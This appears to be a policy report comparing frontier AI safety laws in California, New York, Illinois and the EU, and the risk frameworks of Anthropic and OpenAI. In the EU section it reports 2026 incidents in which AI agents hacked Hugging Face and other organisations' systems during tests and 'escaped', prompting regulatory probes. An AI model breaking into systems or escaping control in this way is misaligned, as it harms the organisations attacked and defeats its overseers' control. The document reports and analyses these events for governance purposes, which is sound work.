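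By early December 2026 the department appears to have issued guidance but no regulations under this power. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that the department's Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) opened a registration portal on 10 November. That gave companies about seven weeks to file. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide written after 17 November, describes only the portal and guidance on the confidential summaries of risks from internal use. Companies must send these summaries within 30 days of the end of each calendar quarter, so the first are due by 30 April 2027 if the requirement starts with the first quarter of that year.

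A California developer can choose another reasonable schedule for these summaries by writing to the state, but a New York developer needs the office's agreement. The New York office may share them with other government bodies and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. The summaries remain exempt from public records requests, so any added scrutiny will come from officials.

Unlike California, New York has arranged for someone to read the frameworks. Hochul launched a research center at Binghamton University, part of the state university system, that will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the center has $55 million in donations and capital. DIGIT is still small. It made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September and planned to add staff over the following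 months, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. The act does not require anyone to publish what these reviewers conclude about a particular company, although from 2028 DIGIT must produce a yearly report with anonymised information on incidents and anything else it considers relevant to safety.

Some New York lawmakers already want to go further than the act, which has not yet taken effect. PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes a bill, not yet law, known as RAISE Act 2.0. It would fine developers up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. It would also require yearly outside safety audits, quarterly reports on research carried out by AI, and a senior officer's certification of the company's filings. The bill would cover any developer that had spent more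 than $1 billion on its models over three years, including well-funded laboratories with few sales.

### Illinois's yearly audit

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also called SB 315, in July 2026. The bill had support from both parties. It passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

Under the enacted text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the requirements for transparency reports, confidential summaries and registration start on 1 January 2027. The duties to publish a framework and have an audit start on 1 January 2028. Short accounts of the act often give only the first date. The later start for frameworks will make little difference to readers, because California already requires the same companies to publish them.

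Illinois follows New York's model for registration, with the same ownership rules, daily penalty and public list. But a company must renew its statement every year instead of every two, and it files with the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which charges developers for its costs.

Illinois also changed the transparency report by requiring summaries of a model's risk assessments to appear in a machine-readable format, which software can process directly. If companies use consistent formats, a researcher could collect the results for dozens of models without copying them out of long system cards. The act prescribes no common format, so companies may well choose incompatible ones.

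Illinois's main addition is an annual audit. Each large developer must hire an independent third party to check whether it complied with the act's section on frameworks and publication. That section requires a company to follow its own framework, so the auditor has to compare what the company promised with what it did. The section also contains the rules on redactions, false statements and internal-use summaries, so the auditor can ask whether a redaction was necessary, which no official in California routinely does. The audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section.

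Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the company may not make the auditor's payment depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor is entitled to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the act. The company may require the auditor to read sensitive material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

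The auditor then writes a report on whether the company "substantially complied". The report must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls in detail, explain how the audit was carried out, and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings.

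The company sends the Agency and the Attorney General the redacted copy of the audit report, and if they ask for access, the act again provides for a redacted version. The act also exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected that officials might sometimes obtain one. It does not specify how, though the Attorney General could presumably seek one in a lawsuit. The company must keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is deployed, plus five years.

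Suppose Larkspur's framework promises that outside testers will spend two weeks attacking its filters before every release. In 2028 an auditor finds that the testers had only nine days with one model because the company had moved up the launch. The auditor's report would record the shortfall, Larkspur's explanation and a recommendation. The Attorney General could use it as the starting point for a case, and anyone comparing Larkspur with its rivals could cite it. Under California's law, the same breach might come to light only if an employee reported it.

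If Larkspur had promised only "appropriate outside testing", the auditor would probably have reported full compliance, because the audit does not assess the framework's quality. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the next year. The ban on payment tied to results does not remove that incentive.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the act's audit requirement as a move from transparency to independent verification. The act requires a company to hire an auditor every year from 2028 but sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so some of the first reports may not appear until 2029.

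### The three laws compared

| State | What companies publish | What they file with the state | What an outsider audits | Who enforces | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework; transparency reports | Internal-use summaries; incident reports | Nothing | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | Framework, "in detail"; transparency reports | Disclosure statement every two years; internal-use summaries; incident reports | Nothing | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
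| Illinois | Framework; transparency reports with machine-readable summaries; audit summary and redacted audit report | Yearly disclosure statement; internal-use summaries; incident reports; redacted audit report | Yearly compliance with the framework and publication duties | Attorney General; Emergency Management Agency for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |

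Developers must report incidents within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum penalty in California is $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations.

### Whether federal law will replace them

Congress could override all three laws by statute (preemption), but had not done so by early December 2026. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed federal moratorium on state AI regulation by 99 votes to 1 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not repeal any state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

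The passage of a federal law is not much easier to predict after the November 2026 elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, that members of the new Congress want stricter AI rules but that any bill would have to survive a veto from an administration that prefers light regulation. Meanwhile, the administration has acted without new legislation. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report that in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. They consider such interventions a poor substitute for a statute and want Congress to create an expert agency to enforce safety testing and transparency.

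Supporters of preemption mostly object to the possibility of having many different state laws. The Free State Foundation (2026), a think tank that favors light regulation, warns that a developer could in theory face 51 different laws on the same activity and that the burden would fall hardest on startups. An essay in Lawfare adds that early rules can entrench the large companies best able to comply with them. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), Perault and Ramaswamy argue on constitutional grounds that Congress should govern the national AI market while states police harmful uses within their borders, and that states gain no extra authority when Congress fails to act. They wrote for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, and published before New York and Illinois finalized their laws.

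The states reply that someone has to act. When Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she said that building on California's law created "a unified benchmark" while the federal government lagged behind, according to the signing statement in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) likewise describes a common regulatory template across the three states. Some support also comes from the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three laws for the center-right American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

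The complaint about startups is a fairly weak objection to these laws. A company with less than $500 million in revenue needs no framework, audit or registration and pays no fee, and most startups never train a model above the threshold. The worry about entrenchment is more justified for a company that has just crossed the revenue line. If the fees are split equally, it will pay as much as the largest developer. Its audit may also cost nearly as much.

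The strength of the patchwork argument also depends on the duty. A framework published online is available to readers in every state, so a second state that requires the same document adds little work. Filings, fees and audits do accumulate from state to state, and RAISE Act 2.0 would widen the differences. A uniform federal law could be stricter or weaker than the state laws it replaced, so a company that wants a single standard and a critic who wants outside audits could both support preemption, depending on the terms. CSIS suggests that the measures the states have in common could serve as the blueprint for a federal law.

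Illinois and New York have already planned for possible federal rules. New York may let a company meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule, but the company would still have to meet the state's requirements for frameworks, transparency reports and registration. Illinois would accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its entire act, but only if that standard also required independent audits.

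## The European Union: a full document for the regulator and a summary for the public

In the three American states, officials and the public read the same framework. In the European Union, a company that follows the EU's code of practice gives its full framework to the European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for general-purpose AI models. The public gets a summary or, in some cases, nothing.

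### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

The binding duties are in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the American threshold. If Larkspur trained a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, it would owe no transparency report in California, but the EU would presume that the model had systemic risk. Many of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 could be in the same position, since Kaplan puts most of them under 10^26 operations.

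CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four duties that Article 55 of the Act places on developers of these models (CSET, 2025). Developers must evaluate the models, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure. None of these duties requires them to publish a framework. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later.

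The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties, so the Commission appointed independent experts to draft a Code of Practice, which it published on 10 July 2025. One of the Code's three chapters, on safety and security, covers risk frameworks. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. However, the text of the safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, notes that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. The Code is also not legally binding, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out. To fine a signatory that ignored one of the Code's rules, the Commission would presumably have to show that the company had broken the Act itself.

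By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Far fewer companies will probably have to give the AI Office a framework, because the safety chapter is relevant only to those with a systemic-risk model. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chapter's chairs said they had drafted it assuming the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years.

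Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list of signatories either. The Act still binds such companies if they offer a systemic-risk model in the EU, and they have to demonstrate compliance by other adequate means. CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour the Commission will want from them. A company that does not sign may therefore do much of the same work, but it has not promised to send the AI Office a framework within a fixed time or to publish a summary.

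### What the framework must contain

The chapter's numbered rules are called measures. Measure 1.1 requires a framework to give a high-level description of the company's methods for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The framework must also cover:

- the points in a model's life at which the company will run quick additional tests, for example after a certain amount of training;
- the tiers of risk it has defined, and how it uses them to decide whether a risk is acceptable;
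- the safeguards it would need at each tier;
- when it expects to have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks;
- how it will update the framework.

A tier serves the same purpose as a threshold. For the most serious risks, tiers must be measurable and based at least partly on what a model can do. Larkspur's rule about a twofold advantage over a search engine would qualify, but a promise to watch for "substantial help" probably would not. The company must also have at least one tier that its model has not reached, so it has to add a higher one if a model reaches the top tier.

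No American state requires the forecast. It can be a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and the company must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. Larkspur might estimate a 60% chance that by the end of 2027 it will have a model that gives science graduates a threefold advantage. The AI Office could use the estimate to prepare and later check how well the company predicted its own progress.

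The European chapter includes three elements that METR found in the voluntary frameworks but that California's law omits. A signatory may develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and must otherwise halt development or release. It must also explain how it drew out the model's full abilities in testing. The chapter covers a wider range of risks than California's law. Every signatory must assess large-scale manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and must look for other systemic risks, including those to public health and fundamental rights.

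The company still decides how much risk is acceptable. CSET argues that defining the criteria in advance prevents a company from relaxing its standards just before a release. That is true only while the framework stays the same, and a company can revise it at any time, so the rules on updates matter a great deal.

### Deadlines and the changelog

A company confirms a framework by giving it the approvals its own governance procedures require. It must do so within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a systemic-risk model, and at least two weeks before it puts the model on the EU market. Under Measure 1.4, the company then has five business days to give the AI Office unredacted access to the framework. The office should therefore have the framework about a week before the model comes out. The chapter does not require the company to wait for the office's approval before releasing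 the model.

Under Measure 1.3, any update must include a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. The company must explain even changes it considers minor, which California does not require. It must give the AI Office access to the new version within five business days of confirming the update.

Signatories must also assess their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if they have reason to think that a framework has become inadequate or that they are not following it. A serious incident or near miss could be such a reason. The assessment must list every time the company departed from its framework since the previous assessment, and explain why. This list would be very useful to an enforcer, but Measure 1.4 covers only the framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to ask for the assessment.

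### The Model Report

The AI Office also receives a Model Report on each model, which is much more detailed than the summaries California requires. The company must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It must supply all evaluation results that help explain the systemic risks, describe how it scored them, and compare them with human performance where it can. It must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which let the office judge for itself whether the company has interpreted the scores correctly.

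In the report, the company also describes how it intends to develop the model over the next six months and how its future models may differ. It attaches any available reports from outside evaluators, subject to confidentiality agreements, and must justify not using any if it used none. It must update the report when something seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. For its most capable models, it must also send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a stronger model is due for release in less than a month.

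The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, and only national security law can justify redactions. If the AI Office believes that a company is acting in good faith, the company may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends an interim version without delay. The interim version must contain the justification but need not include the test results, so a model could be in use for three weeks before the office sees them.

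The duty begins when a company releases a model, so a model used only internally has no Model Report of its own, although reports on released models may describe plans for it. The European chapter has no close equivalent to California's quarterly summaries of risks from internal use.

### When the public gets a summary

Under Measure 10.2, signatories will publish summarised versions of their frameworks and Model Reports, and of updates to them, if and insofar as this is "necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove material to keep safeguards effective or protect sensitive commercial information. The published version of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and of the safeguards.

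The condition can be read in very different ways. A company could argue that publication is never necessary, because the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risks itself. A critic could reply that outside researchers find errors that a regulator misses, so assessing the risks properly requires publication. The chapter's introduction gives the critic some support, because it calls for every measure to be interpreted in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk. But Measure 10.2 does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, and the company will decide first.

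Companies are also exempt from publishing a summary of the Model Report for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If all of a company's models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its framework either. The company must have no reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter appeared or have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report delivered to the AI Office. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores at most slightly higher on relevant benchmarks, and has no known feature that would materially raise the risk.

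This exemption means companies don't have to write a public summary for every small or slightly altered model. A model that clearly advances a company's capabilities would not qualify, so the exemption probably keeps less information from the public than the opening condition could.

Measure 10.2 sets no deadline for publication and, unlike California's law, does not require a company to describe what it has removed.

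### One update and two sets of readers

The AI Office would learn of Larkspur's decision to raise its biology threshold much sooner than readers in California, who could be left confused for three weeks. On Monday 1 March 2027 the company confirms version 2.1 of its framework, which replaces the twofold tier with a threefold one. Larkspur must give the office access by 8 March, two days before it plans to release its new model. The Model Report is due on 10 March, the day of the release.

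| | What the AI Office receives | What the public summary might contain |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, confirmed on 1 March 2027 | "Updated in spring 2027" |
| Change | Biology tier raised from a twofold to a threefold advantage | "We have refined our biology tiers" |
| Reason | Larkspur now believes that its planning test overstates practical laboratory skill | "In light of experience" |
| Forecast | A 60% chance of reaching the new tier by the end of 2027 | Nothing, because Larkspur considers it commercially sensitive |
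| Test of the new model | 45% with the model against 20% with a search engine, with the scoring method and sample answers | "The model did not reach our biology tier" |

An official with both documents can quickly work out that the model's advantage was 2.25 and that it would have reached the old tier. Larkspur needed a higher tier because the model had reached its only biology tier, but the office could ask why it didn't add a threefold tier and keep the twofold one with its safeguards. The office could also ask whether Larkspur had to confirm the new version two weeks before the release. The chapter sets that deadline for "the Framework" without mentioning updates. If the deadline covers them, Larkspur cannot release the model before 15 March.

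Someone who reads only the summary would have no reason to ask any of these questions. The summary contains no false statements, and Measure 10.2 does not clearly require it to include the changelog.

If California's law also applies to Larkspur, the company must publish the modified framework and a justification by 31 March, and Europeans can read both. The European summary therefore matters most for companies and models that the state laws do not cover, such as developers with less than $500 million in revenue.

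### Which summaries companies have published

OpenAI has a clearly labelled public summary, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 May and which is meant to satisfy both European and Californian requirements. In it, the company describes the text as its framework under California's law and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework under the Code. The summary label implies that a fuller document exists for the AI Office.

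Other signatories have public frameworks too, but a public framework is not necessarily a summary under the Code. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compares the Code's measures with the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Even Meta, which refused to sign the Code, has a public document of much the same kind. The Code does not require companies to label their summaries, and the Commission's page on the Code lists signatories but not what they have published.

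METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows outsiders what a full framework might look like. It is a template written for an imaginary developer and based mainly on the Code, with example wording and blanks for a company to fill in.

### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Before its powers took effect, the AI Office relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not yet led to an agreement on access.

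Since 2 August the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for testing and order a company to reduce risks. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers at AI companies and another for businesses that build on their models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

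The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, a Saturday. About ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies had received requests.

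The safety questions concerned security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Signatories' Model Reports should already cover the first two, so the office may have wanted more detail or an answer with legal consequences. It may have had no comparable document from companies that had not signed the Code.

By then the AI Office was also dealing with the summer's incidents, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic's models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the companies also handed over documents voluntarily, but that the office found these insufficient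 and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Commission convened its panel of independent scientists for a special meeting on loss of control.

On 6 November the office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened and which had occurred in Europe. In an interview reported in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained that the office had received incident reports but lacked an overall picture, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

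The Commission received replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

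Any case will have to settle how far the Act applies to models inside a laboratory. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption covers models in testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agrees that the rules do not apply during tests, but says they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bloomberg's sources suggest another argument, that the escapes reflect a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Act applies only after a model has escaped, the Commission will have a weaker claim to information about dangerous internal models before anything goes wrong.

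### Whether the detail should stay confidential

Security is the best reason to keep some of this material from the public. Sample answers from a test on biological weapons could help someone build such a weapon, and a complete list of the defences around a model's weights could help a thief. Commercial secrecy is another reason, because rivals would learn a lot from a company's plans for the next six months or its forecast of when it will reach the next tier.

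Confidentiality may also make companies more candid. The Act's confidentiality rules cover information that signatories send under the chapter. Larkspur's staff would probably write more openly about a broken promise or a doubtful test if they expected only the AI Office to read it. If investors, competitors and lawyers could read it too, the company might choose vaguer wording, and the regulator would learn less. Unlike members of the public, who can only complain, the AI Office can act on what it reads.

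CSET objects that limited publication sharply reduces outside scrutiny of companies. Outsiders can't tell whether the confidential documents are candid, so they have to take the argument about candour largely on trust. They also have to trust the AI Office to read the documents carefully. Before its powers took effect, 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is about four for each of the ten companies that later received safety questions. The chapter's chairs had called for 100 people in the safety unit.

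The events of 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before the public knew, as defenders of a confidential channel would hope. But Virkkunen's remarks suggest that the channel left gaps, which journalists partly filled. Those gaps concerned incident reports, so they are only indirect evidence of how well the office checks the full frameworks.

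The case for secrecy also varies by part of the document. It is strong for test samples and security measures, and reasonable for forecasts. It is weak for the changelog, because knowing that Larkspur raised a tier from twofold to threefold would not help anyone make a pathogen. The Code could require companies to publish their changelogs, with sensitive entries removed, and still keep most of the protection it offers. At present, the AI Office should already have a dated and explained record of every change a signatory makes, while outsiders have to piece together their own from whatever companies publish.

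## Anthropic and OpenAI: a legal document beside a voluntary policy

Anthropic and OpenAI each had a voluntary risk framework before any law required one, and each has since written a separate compliance framework to meet its legal duties. Anyone who wants to know what either company has promised needs to read both documents, because the state may be unable to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy.

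Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before California's law took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to explain how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI followed with its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026.

### Anthropic's two documents compared

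The Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. It sets out tiers for judging how capable a model is in each area, and explains how Anthropic reduces the risks, protects model weights and responds to incidents. When it published the framework, Anthropic said the document was for complying with SB 53 and other regulations, and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary statement of what best practice should be.

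The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies, considers the legal document much weaker than the voluntary policy. Gallagher writes for the group in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the legal document is "significantly thinner" and defines tiers of risk without attaching binding safeguards to them. The table combines Anthropic's and Gallagher's accounts of the compliance framework with the text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

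| | Compliance framework | Voluntary policy, version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Tiers for cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research |
| Safeguards | A description of Anthropic's approach; none tied to a tier, according to Gallagher | For weapons, at least the present protections; for automated research, a list of projects, monitoring and reports |
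| Stopping | Left to Anthropic's discretion, on Gallagher's account | Delay in two situations that depend on competitors |

The compliance framework covers some dangers that the voluntary policy's four thresholds leave out. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, which none of the thresholds address. But the policy has a threshold for AI that automates research, which California's definition does not mention. Gallagher's word "thinner" therefore describes the compliance framework's commitments better than the range of risks it covers.

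Anthropic's automated-research threshold is met if its models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which the company defines as within a factor of five. It is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at twice the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely. Anthropic illustrates the doubling with a year in which computing and efficiency each grow threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years of progress in a single year would be a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

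In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. These protections include filters on dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the filters, and security against theft. For automated research, it mostly promises to take certain actions: pursue ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical AI development, and use AI tools to search those logs for signs of trouble.

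Alongside these plans, Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry. It says that once a model reaches the automated-research threshold, its developer should be able to argue strongly that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally.

The policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it must have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and it will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it instead has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own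 safeguards are as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies in a close race with at least one careless competitor, which may well be the most likely situation. In that case, Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider" pausing. California's law does not require developers to set conditions for stopping, and if Gallagher is right about the compliance framework, a model could reach one of the framework's tiers without its release being held back for that reason alone.

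### What version 3.0 changed

Until February 2026, Anthropic's voluntary policy had a simpler rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment, dating from the policy's first version, not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep risks below acceptable levels. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

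Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that unconditional pledge with the recommendations for the industry, the commitments that depend on competitors, a public list of safety goals and regular reports on risk. Anthropic argued that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while the others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

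Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason. Gallagher reports that he wrote that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because finding such capabilities could force a slowdown while competitors kept building. He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

Critics thought the old rule was meant to be inconvenient. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the fixed safety levels existed to make Anthropic do what it had agreed to do, even at great expense, or at least admit that it had not.

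Karnofsky and Mowshowitz could both be right, because a rule that can stop a company's main product also gives the company a motive to misjudge that product. Anthropic reduced this motive by weakening the rule. It could instead have kept the rule and let outsiders decide whether a model had reached a threshold, but a company that feared falling behind its competitors would still have had a reason to drop the rule.

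The new public goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap are meant to put pressure on the company in another way. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an early aim of such policies was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Anthropic does not treat the goals as firm commitments, but it promises to report publicly on whether it meets them.

One of Anthropic's goals was to become at least as good at finding ways past its own chemical and biological filters as all the participants in its public reward program combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It judged this by comparing an automated system with the reward programs it had run on its biological filters between April and September. The date and comparison make this goal easier to check than most thresholds, but Anthropic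 assessed its own performance and would not have had to halt anything if it had failed.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1 clarified that Anthropic could pause even when no commitment required it to. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of its risk reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 narrowed access to fully unredacted risk reports from all staff with ordinary clearance to at least 200 employees. It also required Anthropic to disclose when it had redacted the public copy.

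The automated-research threshold changed twice in these revisions. Version 3.0 described AI compressing two years of progress into one, which could have meant doubling either the rate of progress in AI capabilities or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning. In version 3.4, Anthropic added that steady progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. The company reasoned that a steady trend might continue without accelerating, and it wanted the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. But under this definition, AI could be doing much of the work that sustains progress without meeting the threshold.

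### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explicitly bars the company from deploying a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds acceptable levels, unless further measures reduce that risk sufficiently. OpenAI identifies this document as its framework under California's law, so the state could seek a penalty if the company broke the rule. However, OpenAI decides how much risk is acceptable, and it uses a "holistic judgment" of the evidence to decide whether a model has reached a threshold. The framework has no equally explicit rule for halting development.

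OpenAI's legal document sets three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The second weapons tier repeats the Preparedness Framework's wording about "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, so OpenAI carried at least one of its voluntary thresholds into the legal document. As a precaution, OpenAI has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

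The list of risks also includes harmful manipulation, but without defined tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The European code requires signatories to assess large-scale manipulation, so the AI Office may want more than the public document contains.

The framework is much less specific about safeguards than about tiers. OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures without listing what each tier requires, and says it "may" consult outside experts. The Preparedness Framework ties at least some safeguards to capability ratings. According to Gallagher, a "High" rating for cybersecurity should trigger protections against misalignment, although OpenAI disputes that reading in the case of GPT-5.3-Codex.

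OpenAI says that its voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. It also notes that the framework does not depend on legal computing thresholds. Anthropic's voluntary risk reports likewise cover all its publicly released models, whatever their size. In the United States, a voluntary policy may therefore be the only framework that applies to a powerful model below the legal threshold.

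### Which document is binding

Each company has named the document it regards as its framework under California's law, and a lawsuit over a broken framework would most naturally start with that document. Suppose Larkspur's voluntary policy requires filters for any model that gives users at least a twofold advantage over a search engine, while its compliance framework promises only "appropriate safeguards" for each biology tier. If Larkspur releases a model with a 2.25-fold advantage and no filters, it has clearly broken the voluntary policy, but the state would have to show that Larkspur had also broken the vaguer compliance framework.

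California's act defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and mitigating catastrophic risks. The Attorney General could argue that Anthropic's published voluntary policy also meets this definition, even if the company designates a different document as its framework. Anthropic would reply that the policy uses its own definition of catastrophic risk and expressly leaves statutory duties to separate documents.

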